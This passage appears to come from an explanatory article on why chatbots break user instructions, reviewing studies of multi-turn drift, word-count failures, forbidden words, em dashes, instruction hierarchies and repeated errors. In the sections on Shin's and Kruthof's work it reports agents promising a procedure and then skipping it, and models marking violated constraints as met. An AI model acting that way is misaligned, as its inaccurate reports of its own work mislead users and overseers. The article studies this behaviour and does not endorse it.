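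Several differences between the studies could explain why only one finds a decline. The simplest is that ComplexIF's conversations may be too short to reveal a slow decline. ComplexIF estimates a rise of 0.53 percentage points per turn with a standard error of 0.46, which is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.4 points per turn. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's fall of up to 12%, if spread evenly over the conversation, would be about a quarter of a point per turn, which ComplexIF could easily have missed.

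This may not be the whole explanation, since the models tested in SEQUOR sometimes broke a constraint within a few turns. In one set of conversations, the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its opening level at each replacement and then declined again, often faster than at the start. So late in a conversation, a model can still follow a new instruction about as well as it did at the beginning, but it has more trouble continuing to follow an old one.

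The two studies also differed in who wrote the earlier replies in the conversation history. In ComplexIF, every model received the same earlier replies, which GPT-5.4 or Claude had written when the benchmark was built. In SEQUOR, each model continued from its own replies, including any that had already broken the rule. A model that dropped its snarky tone at turn 12 would have a polite example to copy at turn 13. Neither study tested whether this accounts for the decline.

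Some of SEQUOR's conversations also exceeded the model's input limit, so the software dropped the oldest messages, perhaps including a constraint from the first turn. But this can't explain the 27% fall when constraints were randomly added and replaced, because the active constraints in those conversations were never more than about 15 turns old.

Errors by SEQUOR's judge, GPT-OSS 120B, are a smaller worry. On test replies that researchers had designed to be clearly right or wrong, it caught nearly 99% of violations but wrongly rejected 11.5% of compliant replies. The chatbots' true accuracy may therefore be somewhat higher than reported. These wrongful rejections would produce a decline in measured accuracy only if they became more common as the conversation went on.

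The lamp seller gave three constraints in the first message and was on the fourth draft. Neither study suggests that the length of the chat alone would make the chatbot much more likely to break them at that point. Someone who sets a house style in the morning and is still using the same chat in the afternoon has more reason to worry.

### Which constraints fail most often?

LIFT, published by Goldstein and colleagues in October 2026, asks models to write a document on a given topic, usually with an outline and separate constraints for different sections. One section might have to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. LIFT tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. Each score is a weighted share of the constraints met, so the scores look much higher than they would if a document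 had to meet every constraint to count.

The strongest models nearly always followed the outline, covered the required content and used the right number of emoji. Results varied most for lists, tables, code samples and letter case (for example, writing a section entirely in capitals). Models with similar overall scores could have different weaknesses. On code samples, for example, Kimi K3 scored 0.98, while three other leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.83.

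Models followed constraints on a single section more reliably than constraints on the whole document. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each constraint applied to one section and 0.71 when all of them applied to the whole document. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.88 and 0.65. The number of constraints does not explain the difference, since every model except Qwen3.8 still did significantly worse on whole-document constraints when the researchers compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer. Some of these failures may be due to conflicting constraints, because LIFT's software does not check all of a task's constraints against one another.

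Across all of Vasileva's tasks, models avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time and left out digits 83% of the time, but produced the exact number of paragraphs only 40% of the time. When other constraints were added, compliance with rules about structure and order fell about twice as fast as compliance with rules about vocabulary. In the lamp exchange, the chatbot likewise drops "innovative" after one complaint but keeps getting the length wrong.

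Many of these failures were near misses. Vasileva also gave partial credit, so that a 48-word reply to a request for 50 words would score about 0.96. Models did much better on this measure than under strict pass-or-fail scoring. They evidently interpreted many of the constraints correctly but still broke them, which leaves unexplained why a chatbot breaks a rule it can repeat back.

Instructions about behaviour fail in other ways. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. The agents worked with simulated versions of 35 services, such as email, calendars and payment systems. The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

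Some tasks came with instructions about how to do the work. The agents most often broke instructions about what to say and how to present it, when to ask rather than assume, and which procedures to follow. In 30.6% of the failed attempts at these tasks, the agent did the job correctly and failed only by breaking an instruction. For example, an agent might rearrange a dinner correctly but not send the text message the user always wants afterwards.

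No model was best in all nine categories. GPT-6 Astra broke 1.1% of the instructions about clarification and assumptions, the lowest rate of any model. Gemini 3.8 Flash was best at doing things in the required order, and GLM 5.2 was best at following procedures. DeepSeek V4 Flash was worst in every category.

Agents also ignored a direct instruction to ask for missing information. In one set of tasks, the prompt told them to search the connected services and ask the user about anything they could not find there. In 29.5% of attempts, they finished without a reply from the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts in which the user replied. GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96.2% of attempts, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 47.7%.

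MultiVerse overstates how often agents fail at ordinary work, because its task writers had to find tasks that a strong model failed. For the tasks with extra instructions, they chose instructions they expected to cause failure, so the ranking of categories partly reflects which instructions they thought of.

The study also found that results varied between attempts at the same task. Yang and colleagues ran every task three times with each model and software setup. On average, 49.2% of attempts succeeded, but all three succeeded in only 32.9% of cases, so one good reply is weak evidence that the next will be good.

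### How the newest models compare

The highest scores on professional tasks are well short of perfect. *DAYJOB*, a rankings page from the AI benchmark company Surge AI, includes results for ComplexConstraints, in which some requirements depend on others or apply only under certain conditions. GPT-6 Astra leads with 70.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 70.3% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 70.1%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.2%.

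Scores are lower when the rules are long. In HANDBOOK.md, an agent must do office tasks while following a company handbook of about 100 pages. Surge AI ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 52.3%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 47.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 47.1%. Gemini 4 Argon, which nearly tops the other ranking, scores 36.6%.

Some of these models are slightly older than GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better. The scores can't be compared with ComplexIF's, because the tasks differ and experts wrote the criteria for ComplexConstraints. A request for a 50-word product description is far simpler than one involving a 100-page handbook, so a current model with time to reason would probably follow it correctly more often than the models did in these tests.

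## Why does a chatbot break a rule it can repeat back?

A chatbot can repeat "exactly 50 words" by copying text that is already in its input. To obey the rule, it has to write a good description and stop at the 50th word. It can easily write a good description that is too long or too short.

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) measured this gap. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as limits on resources. In the main test, the user kept asking for improvements, such as more novelty or one more component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof had the model restate the constraints, but kept both the request and the answer out of the conversation. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average, and the only poor ones had hit a limit on output length.

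The proposals still departed from the briefs. The share of runs that stretched or broke a constraint despite restating it correctly depended on the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, it ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Opus classed 91% of the cases as stretches, not outright violations. Human raters, who did not know which test a proposal came from, found violations in 7.7% of the single-reply runs they checked and 36.6% of those with repeated requests for improvement.

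The brief was still in the input, and the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the space available, so forgetting can't explain why the models broke its rules. Kruthof leaves the cause open. Some of the drift may come from models giving more weight to the latest request. If that request is to add a component, for example, following it can push a plan over its budget.

A model can also follow a rule it cannot state. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports that after further training taught a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes, its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while its score for listing its constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. That rule came from training, not a user's message, but the result is further evidence that stating a rule and following it are separate abilities.

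### Exact lengths

The lamp example shows the best-understood failure. A model has no built-in word counter. It draws on earlier text through a mechanism called self-attention, and *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) points out that nothing in this mechanism adds one for each new word. Counting tokens would not solve the problem, because a word may take several tokens. The model also has to end its last sentence naturally at word 50, and it cannot go back and trim an earlier one.

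Xie and Lee tested this explanation by putting the count into the text. They asked models for passages of an exact length, from 1 to 1,000 words. With a plain request, GPT-4.1 hit the target 1.9% of the time. They then told the models to print a countdown as they wrote, with one number before each word, and removed the numbers before measuring the length. GPT-4.1's success rate rose to 94.2%, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 0.7% to 86.8%. The models and targets were the same, so this is strong evidence that losing count was the main obstacle.

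However, the countdown lowered GPT-4.1's quality score by almost one point on a set of ordinary questions with required lengths. Having the model write an unconstrained draft first, then rewrite it with the countdown in the same reply, recovered much of the loss.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested 26 models on targets from 16 to 8,192 words or, in Chinese, characters. Their score allows for near misses. If *d* is the difference between the actual and requested lengths, divided by the requested length, the score for an exact target is:

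- 100 × *e*^(−2*d*) when the text is too long or exactly right
- 100 × *e*^(5*d*) when the text is too short

The lamp seller's 63-word first draft, which is 26% too long, would score just under 60. When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. Limits were much easier to meet. When asked for "at most" a certain length, 19 models scored above 90, since a short reply stays within the limit however badly the model counts.

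Most models handled short word targets reasonably well and did much worse on long ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, a central problem is that models misjudge how many words they have already written. This would also explain how a chatbot can say that a 57-word draft has 50 words.

Hidden reasoning, which gives a model space to count, seems to help some models. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, produced the exact length in 41.6% of Xie and Lee's tests without a countdown. Another, o3-mini, had the best LIFEBench score, 75.4. But DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons, scored 47.7, lower than the 54.3 of DeepSeek-V3, which does not.

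A chatbot that can run code can count words more dependably, because a short program does it without error. The chatbot still has to run the program on the final text and fix any mismatch. Neither study let models do this, and both used models from 2025 or earlier, so a current chatbot asked for 50 words probably fails less often than the models they tested.

### Forbidden words

A user who forbids a word usually has to name it, which puts the word into the model's input. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes how mentioning a topic makes a model more likely to bring it up, even when the instruction is to avoid it. In the paper's example, a chatbot must avoid discussing American universities and talk about British ones instead. Extra training on artificial examples taught models to avoid whichever topic the instruction named.

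In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found a similar rebound immediately after an instruction not to mention something. The rebound was stronger when longer or more meaningful text followed the instruction, while repetition helped suppress the concept.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested whether prohibitions usually backfire, using 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious answer, such as Paris for the capital of France. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered each prompt with and without an instruction not to use the obvious word. Rana first measured *P*₀, the probability that the model would give that word when nothing forbade it. The model broke the rule in 5% of its answers when *P*₀ was below 0.2, and in 44% when *P*₀ was 0.8 or more.

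The fitted relationship is:

probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + *e*^(2.95 − 2.76*P*₀))

This gives a violation rate of about 6% for a word that had a 10% chance of appearing without the instruction, and about 42% for a word that had a 95% chance. The instruction therefore helps a good deal even with the most likely words, but often fails to keep them out.

Naming the word sometimes backfired. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model failed, and in 13% of those where it succeeded. In most failures, the instruction lowered the probability, but not enough. For the words the model was most likely to use without the instruction, it cut the probability by an average of 0.90 when the model succeeded and 0.19 when it failed.

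The model calculates each token in 28 successive stages, called layers, and Rana traced the difference to the last six. Replacing the activity in the late layers with activity from a run without the instruction largely undid the instruction's effect, which is causal evidence that the suppression happens there. It is still unclear why the suppression works for one prompt and not another.

This result comes from one small model on an unusually hard task. A model forbidden to say "Paris" has no other good one-word answer, but when a lamp seller bans "innovative", the model has plenty of other words to use.

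*Don't Say It!* (2026) used a task closer to ordinary writing, the word game Taboo, in which a player describes a target without using certain related words. With reasoning off, gpt-oss-20b avoided the forbidden words in 24.7% of its descriptions when it wasn't given the list and 72.2% when it was, so it still used forbidden words in 27.8% of descriptions despite having the full list. With reasoning on, its only remaining violations were other forms of a forbidden word, as when a player who can't say "swim" says "swimming".

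So naming a forbidden word can make it more likely in a particular reply, but on average the instruction works. This fits Vasileva's finding that models avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time. It may still help to say what to use instead. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that models follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y", but this is an interpretation of its results that the study did not test directly.

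### Trained habits

The same coding study found that models met more than 99% of constraints that matched their usual way of writing a program. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for constraints that went against those habits, whatever the wording. Many users know the problem from the em dash, which ChatGPT became notorious for overusing.

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. Some requests banned markdown, the plain-text codes that produce headings, bullet points and bold type. Others also included the instruction "Do not use em dashes". The table gives the number of em dashes per 1,000 words.

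| Request | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Markdown and em dashes banned | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even when explicitly told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 used slightly more than the 3.23 per 1,000 words that Freeburg counted in eight published essays by people. In 5,000-word essays, its rate rose to 6.97. The model had dropped headings and bullet points completely, so it could act on a formatting instruction, but em dashes were harder to stop.

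Claude Opus 4.6 is the best evidence that a model can follow an instruction despite a strong habit, because its em dash use fell from 8.46 to zero. GPT-5.4 also reached zero, but it hardly used em dashes to begin with, so the test was easy for it.

OpenAI had acknowledged the problem a few months earlier. On 14 November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" if users ban em dashes in their custom instructions, which are standing preferences saved in the settings. The same request in an ordinary message might still fail, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*. OpenAI was more cautious in its own post, quoted in heise online's *Sam Altman*, saying that ChatGPT was "better at not using em dashes" when custom instructions forbade them. The company did not remove em dashes by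 default.

Freeburg's tests don't show whether that fix worked, because Freeburg put the ban in the request itself and used the developer interface, without custom instructions. The tests do show that a later OpenAI model could obey a ban in an ordinary request.

The source of the habit is less certain. Preference training is an obvious possible cause, since raters may reward prose that looks polished, and the differences between companies suggest that training choices matter a great deal. Freeburg proposes that models first pick up the tendency from markdown, which uses dashes to separate things, and that later training strengthens or weakens it. The only direct before-and-after comparison used a small Llama model. It produced four em dashes in about 8,000 words before the later training and none afterwards, so in that case training removed the habit. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same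 comparison on GPT-4.1, because the company has not released the earlier version. Other proposed sources include the 19th-century books in the training data.

### Instructions the user cannot see

A chatbot may also break a user's rule because it is following a conflicting rule from someone else. For example, a lamp shop's chatbot might have a system prompt that limits every answer to 30 words. A customer who asks for 50 words may get 30 and no explanation. This looks like a failure to the customer, even though the chatbot is following the shop's instruction.

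Developers call the order of priority an instruction hierarchy. In the usual version, the system prompt outranks the user, which stops a user from cancelling a company's safety rules. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising the idea. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) recounts how they created examples in which instructions agreed or conflicted, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore the lower-ranking instruction in a conflict. More recent work rewards models for resolving conflicts whose answers a program can check.

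Models do not all follow this order. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models conflicting instructions about format, vocabulary and style. Some tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and others favoured neither. Larger Gemma 4 models gave more weight to the system prompt than smaller ones.

When the user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user. The researchers could predict from the model's internal activity which instruction it would follow, and they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0% by altering that activity. This is causal evidence that the model represents the conflict internally, though it comes from one small model and four kinds of conflict.

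Automated raters may make the order of priority harder to teach. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that language models acting as judges often preferred a reply that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. On a set of fairly simple conflicts, most did significantly worse than random guessing. If a developer used such a judge in preference training, it could reward the wrong choice, but the study did not test this.

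Conflicts like these can make a chatbot break a user's rule. Outsiders rarely see the full system prompt, so it's unclear how many everyday failures these conflicts cause. They also don't explain the lamp descriptions well, because a hidden preference for brevity might produce 30 words instead of 50, but it wouldn't produce 57.

### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

Reasoning before answering can make a model better or worse at following instructions. It should help the model check its work, and in Xu and colleagues' tests it raised success rates on format constraints. But *When Thinking Fails* (May 2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning can make them worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (May 2025) found that compliance fell as the reasoning grew longer, including in the smallest version of Qwen3 and a much larger one.

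Both papers suggest that the model attends less to the user's rule. The second argues that a long chain of reasoning puts more text between the rule and the final answer, which may dilute the model's attention to the rule. A model might spend thousands of tokens on a maths problem and solve it correctly, but fail to answer in capitals as instructed. This explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis.

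Results for newer models are more favourable. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) asked models for references to peer-reviewed journal articles only. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 broke that rule 74.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 66.0%, mostly by recommending conference papers. They sometimes gave fully accurate details of a paper the rule excluded. With reasoning, the violation rates fell to 13.2% and 26.0%, though the pattern of other errors also changed.

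Some of the disagreement probably comes from the type of task. Reasoning can help a model check a draft or a reference against a simple rule, but it may distract the model from the rule when nearly all of the reasoning is about a difficult problem. The age of the models probably matters too. For someone using a current chatbot to write to a fixed format, the recent results are the better guide, and they favour leaving reasoning on.

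### Promising a procedure and not following it

Some rules concern how to do a task, and a user who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the chatbot followed them. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested this with agents that had to check 50 files. They could open each file separately or use a tool that processed the files in a batch. A log recorded what they did.

The paper reports that none of the six models followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions with the default wording. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it. However, the paper describes the default wording only as "check these files". If that was the whole request, using the batch tool broke no rule. Claude's agreement implies that it had seen an instruction about procedure, but the description leaves this unclear.

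With an explicit instruction, "do NOT batch read", the results were very different.

| Model | Default wording | Told not to batch read |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |

Four of the six models mostly did as the user asked. A version that mentioned a next-day deadline also raised Claude's compliance from 0% to 100%. This is odd, since a deadline should make the quick method more attractive. The versions may have differed in more than the phrases quoted in the paper.

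Other tests in the paper are more convincing. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 74.7%, so an easy shortcut clearly mattered, but it can't be the only cause. In another task, which had no batch tool, the agents were told to find and mask personal information before analysing a file, and they complied only 4% of the time. When the instruction was to record a reason for each decision, they complied 97% of the time. Shin attributes the contrast to training that rewards detailed explanations and ignores the order of the steps, but did not examine how the companies trained these models. In a separate test, one correction repaired all 30 sessions that had used the default wording.

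Shin also offers two mathematical arguments, which are weaker than they sound. The first is that a gap between promises and actions is inevitable when training rewards only text. This relies on the assumption that a model will take shortcuts whenever the reward ignores them, and it does not cover training that checks an agent's actions. The second is that nobody can detect the gap from text alone. But Shin defines the gap as the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict, so the conclusion almost follows from the definition. In practice, the text did contain some clues. Language models that read only the text classified 40–53% of sessions correctly on average, against about 33% for random guessing.

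The study had only five to ten sessions for each combination of conditions, and the models it tested are now old. It is therefore decent evidence that an agent can promise to follow a procedure and then skip it, but not that agents nearly always do so.

Kruthof's experiment shows the same mismatch more clearly. The prompts required models to end each proposal with a checklist of the constraints. In the runs where the five commercial models were repeatedly asked for improvements, the judge found 282 cases of a stretched or broken constraint. The models listed that constraint in their checklists in up to 229 of these cases and marked it as met in 223. They never marked a constraint as violated, whether or not the judge considered it satisfied, so they seem to have ticked nearly every box regardless of what they had written.

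## Why does a second attempt often repeat the mistake?

When a chatbot tries again, its failed answer is in the conversation history, and in experiments a wrong answer in the input tends to lead to more wrong answers like it. The effect is large in small and older models and much weaker in the best reasoning models. Some retries fail because the task is too hard for the model, and the two causes are easy to confuse.

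### Requests that arrive in pieces

The best-known evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split each of 600 complete requests into pieces, and GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

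In the paper's headline result, scores fell from about 90% with the full request to 65% when it was split into pieces. Those figures can't describe all six tasks, because even with the full request no model scored above 55 on table captions or 32 on document summaries. In the detailed results, scores fell by an average of 39% relative to each model's own score on the full request, and GPT-4.1's fall was fairly typical.

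| Task | Full request | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Document summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The middle column shows that the rewording did little harm. Across all the models, listing the pieces in one message gave 95% of the full-request score. Spreading the pieces over several turns caused the damage. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to cause it. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

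One of the maths problems shows how an early answer can cause trouble. Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. With all this information, a model can work out that 8 melt each hour, leaving Jay with 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers before then will reasonably give 3 hours.

When the user adds the melting, the model should discard the 3 hours and start again. Suppose it instead keeps the 3 hours as a starting point and adds to it. In this invented example, it calculates that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, for a total of 4.2 hours. The steps sound sensible, but more snowballs melt during the extra 1.2 hours, so 4.2 hours is too short.

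However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document about as well when the researchers revealed it two sentences at a time as when they provided it all at once. A new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

### Less reliable more than less able

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times, so they could separate the effects of lower aptitude and higher unreliability on the average score. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on a request, roughly its best result in ten tries. Unreliability is the 90th-percentile score minus the 10th, or the gap between a good run and a bad one.

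A model that always solves the same six requests out of ten and never the other four averages 60 and has an unreliability of zero. A model that solves each request in six runs out of ten also averages 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100.

Splitting the requests lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same request typically differed by about 50 points. The models could usually still do the task, but their success depended much more on how the conversation happened to go.

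Making the output less random didn't solve this. The temperature setting controls how readily the software picks tokens other than the most likely one. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability on full requests from 17.8 to 2.8. On split requests, unreliability stayed at about 30 even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Even at that setting, a model can produce different outputs from the same input, and one different token early on can change the rest of a conversation.

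The researchers looked through the logs for causes and proposed four.

| Proposed cause | Evidence from the conversations |
|---|---|
| Answering too early | Code and maths scores averaged 30.9 when the first answer came in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth |
| Relying too much on earlier answers | Final answers tended to be 20–300% longer than answers to the full request |
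| Neglecting the middle turns | In summaries written at turn eight, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, against 8% for turns two and three |
| Writing too much | Shorter replies went with higher scores on five of the six tasks |

These are correlations. A request that leads a model to answer early may also be harder, and a long reply may be a result of confusion. The evidence on length is suggestive, though, since even the correct programs were 27% longer when the request came in pieces, perhaps because they still contained material from earlier attempts.

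### Restating the request

Laban and colleagues used four of the tasks to test whether repetition would help. The simulated user restated the request either once at the end or cumulatively at every turn.

| How the user gave the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
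| Everything so far restated at every turn | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Restating everything at the end recovered about half of the loss. Restating it at every turn recovered less, which is odd because the last message contained the whole request in both cases. The paper does not explain the difference.

The study's best evidence that old turns do harm comes from comparing the second and fourth rows. In both, the final message contains all the pieces, and in the fourth the model has also had earlier chances to answer correctly. Yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower in the fourth row, and GPT-4o-mini 18. The main difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers, although the comparison can't separate the effect of the old answers from that of the old user messages.

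The simulated users never told the model that an answer was wrong. They also held back information, whereas the lamp seller gave all three constraints at the start. The study therefore better matches a seller who asks for a description and mentions the word limit only after seeing a draft. Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse than their simulations, since real users may never supply everything the task needs. But real users can also tell the model that an answer is wrong, which might help.

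### Did the models lose ability or misread the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, arguing that models fail because they misread what the user means. They consider answering early a reasonable response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalises evasive replies. If the user then adds a detail without objecting, the model may take that as approval of its first answer.

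They write the argument as an equation, where *C* is the conversation so far, *I* is a possible intention and *R* is a reply:

*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*), summed over all possible intentions

Liu and colleagues argue that a model's ability to carry out a request it has understood stays fairly stable, but its ability to work out the request from the conversation collapses.

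Liu and colleagues' remedy is a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the chatbot to answer. The mediator follows short guidelines that another model derived from pairs of failed conversations and successful full requests, using five examples from each task. The researchers tested the mediator on four of the earlier study's tasks, but presented the pieces of each request in a logical order because they thought the study's random order was unfair.

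| Model | Full request | One piece per turn | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(GPT-5.2's four task scores actually average 91.1 for full requests, but this makes little difference.) The mediator recovered more than half of the loss for every model. Reminding the model of what the user had said was not enough. With GPT-4o-mini, a plain summary of the conversation scored only 54.7, and a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier turns scored 56.5.

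The results show that the models could still do the tasks and a language model could often reconstruct the request from the conversation. This contradicts Laban and colleagues less than it seems to, because they also found only a modest loss of aptitude.

However, the test doesn't show that misunderstanding is the main cause. The mediator clarifies the request and also gives the chatbot a fresh start without the old wrong answers. Under one of the guidelines that Liu and colleagues print, the mediator must even ignore the AI's responses. Either change could explain the improvement. To separate them, researchers could give the chatbot the rewritten request with the old conversation still above it. The earlier test that restated everything at the end came close to this, but scores stayed well below those for a single message.

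Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the user has left out necessary information. That is true early in a conversation, but by the end of these conversations the user has normally supplied every piece, and the mediator has no other information from that user. A better model could in principle do the same reconstruction itself.

### How a recorded failure can encourage a repeat

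*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the effect of a single failed attempt more directly. It studied small language models working as agents, which write tool calls, or short commands to other software. When a call fails, developers usually add both the call and the error message to the model's input and let it continue. They expect the error message to make the model less likely to repeat the call.

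Gumaan tested this by calculating how likely the model was to write the failed call before and after the failure went on record. The difference is the corrective gain, *G*:

*G* = log *P*(failed action before the attempt) − log *P*(same action after the failure is recorded)

*G* is positive when the record makes a repeat less likely, as intended, and negative when it makes one more likely. *G* is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

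*G* was negative for all six models on tool calls, and for the three that Gumaan also tested on repairing short programs. It averaged about −1.03 nats per token, which means that recording the failure made each token of the failed action about 2.8 times as likely on average (*e*^1.03 ≈ 2.8).

Gumaan also compared four possible calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. The share after the attempt ranged from 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.88 for the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M. The correct call also became more likely, because it shared most of its text with the failed one, but the increase was much smaller.

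To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that gave no sign of success or failure. This splits the effect into two parts:

- Copying term = log *P*(failed action after the call and a neutral message) − log *P*(failed action before the attempt)
- Meaning term = log *P*(failed action after the call and its error message) − log *P*(failed action after the call and a neutral message)

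The two terms add up to −*G*. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model, the copying term was 11.67 nats and the meaning term 2.24, so *G* was −13.91. Across the models, copying accounted for 83% of the effect.

Error messages had only a small effect on the models. On tool calls, the message slightly increased the chance of a repeat, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again. On program repair, it slightly reduced the chance, but the effect of copying the earlier program was far stronger. For SmolLM2-360M, the copying term was 71 nats, and the error message subtracted less than 1.

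A model also becomes more likely to write a sentence the more often that sentence has already appeared, according to a 2022 study by Jin Xu and colleagues that Gumaan describes. Gumaan found the same pattern with failed calls. Compared with one recorded failure, two failures of the same call raised the call's log-probability by 3.33 nats and three raised it by 4.03, even though an error message followed every attempt.

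An instruction not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability by 0.07 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. Longer and more helpful error messages made no measurable difference either. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

### When deleting the failure makes things worse

If the failed call causes the problem, removing it from the record might solve it. Gumaan tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps each. The model always picked the most likely token.

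| What the software did after a failure | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Blocked the exact text of failed calls | 8% | 42% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failed attempt led to by far the most repetition. It left the model no mistake to copy, but it also restored the exact input that had produced the mistake. A model that always picks the most likely token will turn the same input into the same output.

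A chatbot usually samples its replies, picking among likely tokens with some randomness, so asking the same question in a new chat can produce a different answer. Laban and colleagues recommend trying this when a conversation has gone wrong. They also suggest first combining all the requirements into one message, which changes the input as well. Gumaan did not test sampling, but expects the problem with deletion to persist in a weaker form when there is little randomness.

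The table shows that when the model was told not to repeat failed calls, the fall in repetition was small enough to be chance. Unexpectedly, the model still solved more tasks, and that improvement was statistically significant. Gumaan doesn't know why, and 24 tasks and one model are too little evidence for a firm conclusion. Blocking repeats led to far fewer of them, but the model solved no more tasks. In one case, the blocked model kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it.

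These models were tiny by current standards, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (weights), and they wrote only tool calls or programs. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model, mainly because the larger model copied less. Extending the trend suggests that the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate. It ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which one of the models is left out.

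Repeating a failed call word for word is also different from breaking the same rule again. The lamp seller's second and fourth drafts are both too long, but they may have no sentences in common. Copying could still preserve a draft's structure, and so its approximate length, but these experiments did not measure that.

### How much worse are retries?

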